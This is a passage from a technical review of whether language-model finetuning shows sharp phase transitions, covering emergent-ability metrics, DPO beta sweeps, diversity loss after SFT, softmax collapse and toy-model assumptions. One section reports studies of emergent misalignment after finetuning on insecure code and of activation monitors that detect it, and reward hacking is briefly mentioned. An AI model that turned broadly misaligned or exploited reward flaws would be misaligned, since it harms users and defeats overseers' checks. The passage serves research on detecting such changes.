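Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), explained how gradual improvement can look sudden. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets an answer of L tokens entirely right with probability p^L. They studied pretrained models of increasing size, but the argument applies equally to finetuning.

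| Accuracy per token | 5-token answer fully right | 20-token answer fully right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17% | 0.08% |
| 80% | 33% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

A model with 70% accuracy per token would probably score zero on the long answers in a test of 500 problems, hiding its earlier progress. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the sudden abilities claimed on a large collection of tests appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. For GPT-3 models doing arithmetic, the jumps disappeared when they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers. With a larger test set, even the small models did better than chance.

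The formula is the same as the factor P^T in the RL perceptron, where the harsh metric is also the reward and so actually delays learning. OLMo-2's plateau at the start of RL may therefore be real, but it is not evidence of a jump.

Some sudden improvements remain under a continuous metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on two multiple-choice tests begins to improve at a certain pretraining loss, even when measured by the probability of the correct answer. By contrast, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a re-analysis of thousands of models that found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. However, pooling so many different models could hide jumps that occur at different points. Zhao recommends checking whether a claimed jump also persists when the prompt or test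 subset changes.

A true jump remains a jump under any continuous, reversible change of scale. Log-probabilities are a useful check on jumps in accuracy because they can't turn a smooth change into a jump, as scoring against a threshold can.

### Varying β in DPO

Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, reports a phase transition in DPO as β varies. The study finetuned Mistral-7B, LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B with LoRA, at 13 values of β from 0.0005 to 0.1. Each run had 200 steps with four comparisons per step. Afterwards, 14 short probes tested logic, arithmetic, output format, negation and resistance to false claims. A probe's score is a difference in log-probability per token, and is positive if the model favours the correct answer. (Pollanen calls a larger β stronger "alignment pressure", whereas in the KL-penalized objective a larger β means weaker optimization of reward.)

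In Mistral-7B, the average score on the three logic probes was positive only at β = 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012.

| β | Average logic score | Logic probes answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −0.65 | 2 of 3 |
| 0.006 | −0.23 | 1 of 3 |
| 0.008 | +0.16 | 1 of 3 |
| 0.009 | −0.06 | 1 of 3 |
| 0.010 | +0.04 | 1 of 3 |
| 0.012 | +0.15 | 1 of 3 |
| 0.015 | −0.04 | 1 of 3 |
| 0.050 | −0.44 | 1 of 3 |

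The model answered no additional logic probes correctly inside the band. It answered the most probes correctly where its average score was lowest. Zero is a meaningful boundary for a single probe's score but not for the average, because one high score can outweigh two wrong answers.

The sign changes could also be noise, because the main sweep trained only one model per β. At β = 0.006, five seeds had a standard deviation of about 0.13, so it would not be unusual for two runs to differ by 0.2. Scores at neighbouring β values between 0.008 and 0.020 differ by at most 0.22. At β = 0.01, the five-seed average was +0.29, compared with +0.04 in the main run. The score for resisting false claims changed even more, from +1.25 in the main run to an average of −0.75.

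The sweep does suggest that logic scores are highest in a broad band of intermediate β. Pollanen also points to a 37% drop in the roughness of training (how much the preference margin fluctuates from step to step) between β = 0.008 and 0.009, but this too compares single runs. The other two models had no such band. In LLaMA-2-7B, runs with a larger preference margin had lower logic scores (correlation −0.91 over the 13 values of β). That is a good reason not to choose a model by its margin, whether or not a transition exists.

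The second claim is hysteresis, which means that the result depends on the path taken to the final setting. With five seeds each, Pollanen trained Mistral-7B either for 200 steps at β = 0.01, or for 200 steps at 0.02 followed by 200 at 0.01. The second path gave worse average scores:

| Probes | β = 0.01 only | β = 0.02, then 0.01 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.03 |
| Format | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.02 |
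| Resisting false claims | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.11 |

The second path also had twice as many training steps. Pollanen thinks this makes the decline more striking, but longer preference training can itself damage other abilities. A run of 400 steps at β = 0.01 would distinguish between the two explanations.

Path dependence is also common without any transition. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports that models with matching instruction following, refusals and general ability after SFT can still respond differently to the same further training, depending on the last data they saw in pretraining. In physics, hysteresis near a jump means two stable states exist at the same setting, as in the RL perceptron just above its critical penalty. Pollanen's runs were too short to establish that two such states exist.

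Theory gives little reason to expect a jump as β changes. In the linear version of DPO, the best value of βw is the same at every β, so the policy's weights w shrink smoothly as β increases, in proportion to 1/β. A large network could behave differently, but the data for Mistral-7B come from one model size, three logic probes and mostly single runs. That is not enough to determine whether a sharp transition exists, or to justify the term "phase transition" in the strict sense.

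### Where diversity disappears

Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, studied the loss of diversity by asking models for random numbers. They compared four released checkpoints of both OLMo 2 (7 billion parameters) and Tulu 3 (8 billion): the base model and the model after SFT, DPO and RL. The 15 tasks included picking a digit, rolling a die and choosing a prime number. For each task, they began the model's answer in 100 different ways, from "According to my calculations, the number is" to "Yeet! The number is literally", and collected 2,000 valid numbers for each beginning.

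The numbers that the base models gave most often depended heavily on the prompt's wording. After SFT, nearly all wordings gave the same distribution, which resembled one the base model already gave for some wording. DPO and RL then moved probability mostly among the numbers that were most likely in that original distribution. By the end, the share of answers that were one of those numbers was about 1.4 times as high as in the base model for OLMo 2, and 1.3 times for Tulu 3. Random numbers from 1 to 500 were an exception.

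Samanta and colleagues compare the SFT stage to a liquid that suddenly crystallizes around a seed. The resemblance to a seed is partly due to their method, which selects the closest of 100 base distributions after the fact. The agreement between wordings does not depend on that choice, but it shows only a loss of diversity between prompts. A model could give the same distribution for every wording and still use all ten digits equally.

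The study also cannot show whether the change was a sharp transition or a gradual decline over thousands of steps, because it has measurements only from before and after SFT, with no checkpoints in between. It does show clearly that the change happened during SFT.

In a broader study, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) also found that SFT can cause most of the loss of output diversity. They tested several 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, code and stories, and measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning. The table shows the average change at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

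| Version | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (writes out its reasoning) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (RL only) | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The SFT data for Think came from only two other language models, whereas the data for Instruct came from more varied sources. The comparison is confounded because Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after its SFT, and it recovered some of the lost diversity. Still, SFT can narrow a model's answers without a reward. A model that perfectly fits its SFT data gives answers as varied as those data, so if the data contain only one style of answer, the model will answer only in that style.

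These results limit how much theories of the RL objective can explain, because most of the loss in these pipelines occurred before RL began. GX-Chen and colleagues' analysis of the tilted policy is still correct, and their equal-reward rule helps explain why the loss persists, since the rule applies to any imbalance that SFT has created. The Olmo 3 results don't test the tilted policy directly, because the RL stage of Think and Instruct had no KL penalty.

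RL can still narrow answers on tasks it rewards. On school mathematics problems, the RL stage of Instruct removed 37% of the base model's diversity. Losing diversity is not always harmful, because some of it comes from wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues estimate that narrowing among correct answers explains 83% of the loss on an instruction-following test but only 38% on a programming test. An earlier study, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024), likewise found that SFT and reward-based training affect different kinds of diversity.

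### Thresholds created by the softmax

A more extreme collapse has a measurable threshold. *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to rank answers by their average log-probability per token. A Llama-2-7B model learned to rank the best of four answers first in 99.5% of unseen cases, yet 96% of its generated texts degenerated, almost always into repeating the meaningless token "textt". Of 17 base models, 14 collapsed onto one token or the forms of one word.

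The cause is a shift in the model's final hidden state, the vector from which it computes the score of every possible next token. Training adds nearly the same vector to this state for good and bad answers. The ranking loss depends only on differences between answers, so it does little to counteract the shift. But the shift raises some tokens' scores more than others. If the base model scores its top token m points above another token, and the shift raises the other token's relative score by g, the odds of the other token against the top one are exp(g − m). The other token therefore becomes more likely than the top one once g exceeds m.

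With m = 20, raising g from 18 to 22 moves the odds of the new token from about 1 to 7 to about 7 to 1. The shift can therefore grow steadily for a long time with little visible effect, then change the output within a short stretch of training. Across 510 snapshots, no token became the top choice at most positions while its median ratio g/m was below 1. A ratio above 1 was not always enough. In Llama-3.2-3B the ratio reached 2.75, but the token was the top choice at only 29% of positions.

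This is a fast crossover, since the formula has no discontinuity. Li and colleagues used two earlier runs to predict that a full finetuning run would collapse between steps 200 and 300, and it collapsed by step 250. However, most models were trained with only one seed.

Ordinary DPO stayed far from the threshold, with a ratio of 0.12 even after three times the usual training. Its loss nearly stops widening the preferred answer's lead once that lead reaches about 5/β in total, or 0.3 per token at β = 0.1 and 182 tokens per answer. The per-token ranking loss, at β = 0.12, keeps widening the lead until it reaches about 42 per token. A reference model did not prevent collapse under the per-token loss, so ordinary DPO's protection comes from the small lead at which its training nearly stops.

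The softmax also contributes to the jumps that Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026) observed in *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They trained small models on ten sentences whose correct last word has a near-synonym (for example, "longing" and "yearning"). An order parameter that combines the two words' probabilities with the similarity of their vectors sometimes changed by 0.69 in a single training step. They conclude that these jumps are not phase transitions, because the vectors hardly moved and the softmax amplified a small change.

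Their conclusion is probably right, but their numbers overstate the amplification. They report a change of only 0.009 in the gap between the two words' scores, but they computed this gap from vectors rescaled to length 1, not from the scores that enter the softmax. In that step, a word's probability rose from 50% to 95%, which requires its log-odds to rise by 2.9, so the actual scores must have changed a lot. The better evidence is that smaller steps removed some jumps. The word "purpose" took over gradually at a learning rate of 0.00002 but abruptly at 0.00003. A true jump in training time would remain as the steps get smaller, so these look like fast but continuous changes that training passed through in a few large steps.

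### When does narrow finetuning change behaviour?

A sharp transition would matter most in emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from a narrow task to unrelated ones. If it appeared without warning, a safe checkpoint would be weak evidence that the next one was safe. In 2025 Arnold and Lörch studied order parameters for such changes in behaviour. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), Arnold and Lörch found that alignment made up only about 3% of the total behavioural change and degraded last, at 97% of training.

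An earlier paper, *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (Arnold and Schäfer, 2024), describes a general way to locate transitions. The method measures the statistical distance between a model's output distributions at different settings, and it doesn't require choosing in advance which behaviour to track. The distance peaks where the outputs change fastest. A smooth S-shaped curve also has a fastest point, so a peak alone doesn't establish a jump. If alignment accounts for 3% of the total change, the highest peak may also reflect a change of style instead.

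Schreiber and Goldstein finetuned 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code. They used two seeds and saved about eight checkpoints per run. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became broadly misaligned with both seeds. Compared with training on secure code, training on insecure code lowered DeepSeek's final alignment score by 3.1 points out of 10 with one seed and 4.4 points with the other. In the seven runs with misalignment, the models had on average learned 93% of the coding task by the last safe checkpoint. That checkpoint was step 8 of 40 for DeepSeek with both seeds, but for Qwen3-235B it was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other.

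A checkpoint counted as safe if its alignment was not significantly worse than after training on secure code. This again applies a threshold to a continuous score. With four times as many test answers, the smallest detectable difference would be half as large, so a gradual decline would seem to begin earlier. Larger models showed a larger effect, but alignment can fall further without falling more abruptly. After training on bad medical advice, misalignment appeared much earlier, as the model learned the task, so misalignment does not always begin late.

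Measurements of a model's activations may reveal misalignment earlier than its answers do. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tracked seven directions in the activations of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On 468 checkpoints from three datasets not used to develop the monitor, it missed 1.8% of dangerous cases and raised false alarms in 2.0% of harmless ones. Harmless finetuning could also change the activations substantially, so a large change alone does not indicate danger.

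Conversely, a behavioural test can be too insensitive to detect internal changes. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) reports that three of four models reorganized internally during finetuning while their refusal rates stayed near 2–3%, the noise level of the test, and showed no clear transition. It is still undecided whether emergent misalignment involves a sharp transition. Settling this would take many more checkpoints around the onset, more seeds, and a comparison of how steep the decline is at several model sizes.

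## Which assumptions of the solvable models fail for language models?

Nearly every assumption of the solvable models is literally false for language models. Some affect only the numerical values of the predictions, but others determine whether the predicted effect occurs at all.

### Gaussian inputs

Solvable models use Gaussian inputs because a few variances and covariances then fix the joint distribution of the teacher's and student's weighted sums. Text isn't Gaussian, since it consists of discrete tokens, some far more common than others. However, the calculation only requires the sums to be Gaussian, and a sum of many small independent terms is nearly Gaussian whatever the distribution of each term. The formulas therefore often stay correct for any data with the same means and covariances, a property called Gaussian universality.

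Universality can fail when one non-Gaussian feature dominates a sum. Suppose every input entry is +1 or −1, and the teacher and student are perceptrons with an overlap of 0.9. If both spread their weights over thousands of entries, they disagree on about 14% of inputs, as the arccos formula predicts. If the teacher's answer is instead just the value of one entry, the student's sum is 0.9 times that entry plus many small contributions from the others, which together have a standard deviation of 0.44. Those contributions flip the sign of the sum on only 2% of inputs, so the error is much lower than 14% at the same overlap.

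Squared error is more robust to non-Gaussian data, because the average squared difference between two weighted sums depends only on means and covariances. In *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*, Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026) trained a linear student on 50 examples with 30 inputs, each with a two-peaked distribution. With a squared loss, assuming Gaussian data gave the right test error even though the student's outputs were not Gaussian. The Gaussian prediction failed once the loss included some absolute error. Their own formula matched the simulations, but it relies on an unproved extension of a theorem about Gaussian data.

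Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, studied students that combine many random nonlinear features of the input. Earlier theorems establish universality when the numbers of features and examples grow in proportion to the input dimension d. If both grow like d² and the teacher depends on only a few directions, universality fails if either the training or test loss is not quadratic. Wen and colleagues proved that keeping the few non-Gaussian components and treating the rest as Gaussian gives the correct errors. They also cite numerical studies in which Gaussian formulas were very accurate for real data and the features of trained networks.

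Language models train on a logarithmic loss, so the results for squared error don't cover them. Predictions of average error may need only a modest correction for this mismatch. Predictions of reward overfitting are more sensitive, because a rare type of answer that a Gaussian approximation misses can determine whether the true reward keeps rising or collapses.

### A teacher the student can imitate

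In a solvable model, the teacher is a known function, so the theorist can calculate the student's error exactly. If the teacher also has the same form as the student, the student can in principle reach zero error. For language models, no known function defines the best reply to a request for advice, and a network might not be able to represent such a function even if it exists.

If the teacher is too complex for the student, the student cannot learn part of it. For ridge regression on independent Gaussian inputs and a teacher that is a nonlinear function of one weighted sum of the inputs, this part acts like label noise in the high-dimensional limit. If the best linear student explains 80% of the variance of the labels, training proceeds as if the other 20% were random, and the error never falls below 20% of the label variance. Predictions of gradual trends still hold when the teacher is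 too complex, but predictions of exact recovery fail.

Results about the best possible student often also assume that it knows the distribution of the teacher's weights. Maleki and colleagues consider a student that is wrong about this distribution more natural, and list its behaviour as an open problem. With human preferences, there may be no consistent teacher, because raters' choices can violate the Bradley–Terry model.

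### Features that stay fixed

Many solvable students have one layer or learn on top of frozen features, which keeps the equations short. Full finetuning of a language model changes dozens of layers. Fixed features could still be a good approximation if the weights stay close to their pretrained values θ₀, because then

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

The right side is a linear student whose fixed features are the gradients of the output with respect to each weight. The inner product of two inputs' gradients is called the neural tangent kernel. It determines how much training on one input changes the output for the other.

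*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) tested this approximation on RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters, using 16 or 64 examples per class. Finetuning behaved roughly as the linearized theory predicts on 8 of 14 tasks. The criteria were lenient, since the linearized model had to reproduce only half of the improvement from finetuning. With 64 examples per class, kernel regression reached 89.2% accuracy on movie-review sentiment, close to the 89.7% from finetuning, but only 77.8% on classifying questions, where finetuning reached 93.2%.

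Prompting also mattered. Kernel regression came within 3 points of finetuning on some tasks when a prompt recast them as filling in a missing word, but fell up to 16 points short without the prompt. Malladi and colleagues proved that very wide networks follow the linearized theory if the pretrained model already solves the prompted task almost perfectly, so the theory is most reliable when the model needs little improvement from finetuning.

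In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) finetuned the same model using LoRA with an added penalty on the squared distance from the starting weights. The table shows some of their results on sentences from movie reviews.

| Penalty strength | Distance from starting weights | KL divergence from linearized model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
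| 0 | 2.52 | 0.54 | 91.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 93.0% |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 89.3% |

A strong penalty brings the model closer to its linearization, with little loss of accuracy up to a strength of 10. But even at that strength, the two models differ considerably. If the divergence is an average per example in nats, 0.43 is about the difference between assigning 95% and 54% probability to the same answer. Between strengths 0 and 0.5, the distance fell by 72%, but the divergence did not fall.

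Small weight changes are weak evidence for linearity. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) makes the same point and measures the kernel directly in LLaMA 3-8B, a much larger model. The kernel changed early in training, by an amount that depended on the task, so the paper uses the linearized theory as a design guide rather than an exact description.

Linearizing also removes some of the effects that the solvable models explain. A linearized student cannot have the bias toward a sparse subset of pretrained features that diagonal networks show outside the lazy regimes. In the single-unit LoRA model, a linearized correction would keep its random starting direction and remove only about 1/d of the error. The long plateau and the eventual success both require that direction to change.

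### Independent decisions

The RL perceptron's success probability is P^T because every decision has its own random input and earlier answers don't influence later ones. Patel and colleagues list this independence among their model's limitations. A language model generates each token from the ones before it, so a good start can make later steps easier and a mistake can make them fail.

The prediction that the plateau doubles with each additional step depends on the steps being independent. Suppose instead that a model gets the first of 12 steps right half the time, and each later step is right with probability 90% after a right step and 10% after a wrong one. Each step is still right 50% of the time overall, but all 12 are right in 16% of attempts, compared with 1 in 4,096 for independent steps. Each additional step lowers this share by a tenth instead of half. If the reward depends only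 on the last step, the model earns it half the time at any length. SFT can still make rewards more common when steps are correlated.

The plateau also depends on the RL algorithm. Maleki and colleagues describe recent work showing that, for rewards of 0 or 1, many algorithms in effect maximize the average of some function F(ρ), where ρ is the probability of solving a given problem. F(ρ) is ρ for REINFORCE and 2 arcsin √ρ for GRPO, and another option is log ρ. The derivative of F is the weight a problem receives. A problem the model solves 1% of the time gets the same weight as one it solves half the time under REINFORCE, 5 times the weight under GRPO and 50 times under log ρ.

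For independent decisions with T = 12 and P = 0.5, the exact gradient is 4,096 times smaller under REINFORCE than under log ρ, but only 64 times smaller under GRPO. In practice, an algorithm must estimate the gradient from samples, and with 16 attempts per problem, 99.6% of batches would contain no success. A better objective therefore cannot remove the plateau unless the model makes many more attempts.

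Maleki and colleagues name three gaps in the theory of RL with verifiable rewards:

- a solvable description of prompts and answers that would show how many samples each objective needs
- a theory of when right-or-wrong rewards are enough, when richer labels are necessary and how to combine them
- an account of how a checker's false positives and false negatives distort training, and when this leads to reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the reward)

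They also stress that the model trains on its own answers, so its training data change as it learns. In the RL perceptron, the answers change too, but the inputs always come from the same distribution.

### One pass or complete convergence

One-pass theory assumes that every example is new to the student, and most replica calculations describe the student after training has minimized the loss. SFT usually fits neither case, because it makes several passes over the same examples and stops before the loss reaches its minimum.

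One-pass theory treats every example as new, so it can be badly wrong when examples repeat. Suppose a linear student starts from zero and makes 32 passes over half as many examples as dimensions, without label noise. Its error cannot fall below half its initial value, because the examples leave half of the directions undetermined. One-pass theory for the same number of updates, with the best constant learning rate, predicts that the error falls to about a ten-millionth of its initial value. Repetition can also reverse an effect, as when 32 passes of SFT made later RL less successful.

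Theorists can calculate the whole course of repeated training for linear students, but little theory exists for language models. Maleki and colleagues call this gap urgent because developers are running out of new high-quality text and may have to repeat data even in pretraining. They add that no rigorous theory of scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size and data, yet covers transformers.

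### One number for pretraining quality

Several models use a single number, such as α_PT or μ, to describe everything pretraining contributes. In the high-dimensional limit, two runs with the same α_PT then finetune equally well.

In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) tested whether real runs are this interchangeable. They pretrained 278 small transformers that differed only in their initial weights and the order of the data. The data were statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, with each city identified only by a code. They then finetuned the models to give the angle between two lines connecting cities. Each finetuning question used cities only from the Americas or only from the rest of the world, while the test questions mixed the two groups.

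The models' final pretraining losses were within 5% of one another, but their best accuracy on mixed questions during finetuning ranged from 7% to 50%. Only 15 models reached 30%. In a random sample of 43 models, each finetuned ten times, the pretraining run explained 74% of the variance. The differences persisted when Yang and Park finetuned checkpoints with almost exactly the same loss.

They then looked for measurements of the pretrained model that predict its accuracy after finetuning.

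| Measurement before finetuning | Correlation with later accuracy | Share of good models in the best-scoring tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | −0.41 | 7% |
| Summaries of the representation's geometry | at most 0.16 in size | 8–12% |
| How well a linear readout finds the answer | 0.32 | 26% |

Only 5% of the models were good, meaning that they reached 30%. The readout identified more of them than any other measure, although its advantage over pretraining loss was not statistically significant. The readout's correlation rose to 0.64 when finetuning included a penalty on changes to the internal representation. Accuracy on unmixed questions after ordinary finetuning predicted generalization poorly, because most models did well on those questions whether or not they generalized.

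Interventions gave stronger evidence that the representation matters. In a separate version of the experiment, supplying each city's true coordinates raised accuracy on mixed questions from 17% to 90%, while shuffled coordinates had no effect. Training two poor models to imitate a good model's internal activations, before and during finetuning, raised their accuracy from below 10% to about 28%, but training them to imitate its outputs did not help.

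Yang and Park repeated the imitation experiment with Pythia language models, which have ten public pretraining runs at each of two sizes. The task was to combine two learned facts about invented people, such as a person's city and that city's country. At 160 million parameters, the weakest run improved from 22% to 40% by imitating a stronger run's deep layer. In a control that held the run close to its own original activations, it reached 26%. At 410 million parameters, imitation beat this control in 22 of 24 settings that used deep layers.

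If the high-dimensional limit is a good guide, chance differences between runs should shrink as models grow. They showed no sign of shrinking in Pythia, where accuracy after ordinary finetuning ranged from 21% to 32% at the smaller size and from 30% to 54% at the larger size. However, two sizes with ten runs each are too few to establish a trend. A solvable model could also allow differences that remain as models grow, if pretraining had several possible endpoints.

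The theory needs at least a measure of pretraining quality for each task. Two models might have the same pretraining loss, each missing 1% of the variance in the data, while only one lacks the feature that finetuning needs.

The study also offers some support for the assumption of frozen features. When no pretraining statement related the two groups of cities, finetuning on statements that did failed to produce a common map, even though every weight was free to change. None of the 25 finetuned models generalized.

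### How much can toy models explain?

The best argument for toy models is that they isolate causes. Yang and Park could supply a correct map because they had built the world it describes, but nobody can supply one for a language model's knowledge of ethics. Even an unrealistic toy model can refute a general claim. The example with jointly Gaussian true and proxy rewards disproves the claim that optimizing an imperfect proxy must eventually lower the true reward.

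Some models also make numerical predictions that experiments can test, such as the 1/√α_PT law for clean labels in the three-stage model of Patel and colleagues. Experiments have already contradicted the exponent that Halder and Pehlevan predicted for selection by a good judge.

The main objection is that with enough toy models, someone can explain any result afterwards, so agreement with one of them is weak evidence for its mechanism. If better pretraining improves finetuning, the attention model explains it through lower effective noise. If better pretraining slows finetuning, the single-unit LoRA model fits, and if it makes the language model more fragile, the linear theory of overtraining fits.

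Predictions made before the experiment answer this objection if they differ from those of rival theories. Exponents distinguish between theories less often than it seems. When data increase tenfold, an error with exponent 0.5 falls by a factor of 3.2 and one with exponent 0.4 by a factor of 2.5, so telling them apart requires precise measurements or a much wider range of data. Many unrelated statistical models also predict an exponent of 0.5. A better test would change one possible cause while holding the others fixed, for example by adding steps to an RL task while keeping the initial success rate the same. If rare rewards alone cause the plateau, it should last about as long as before.
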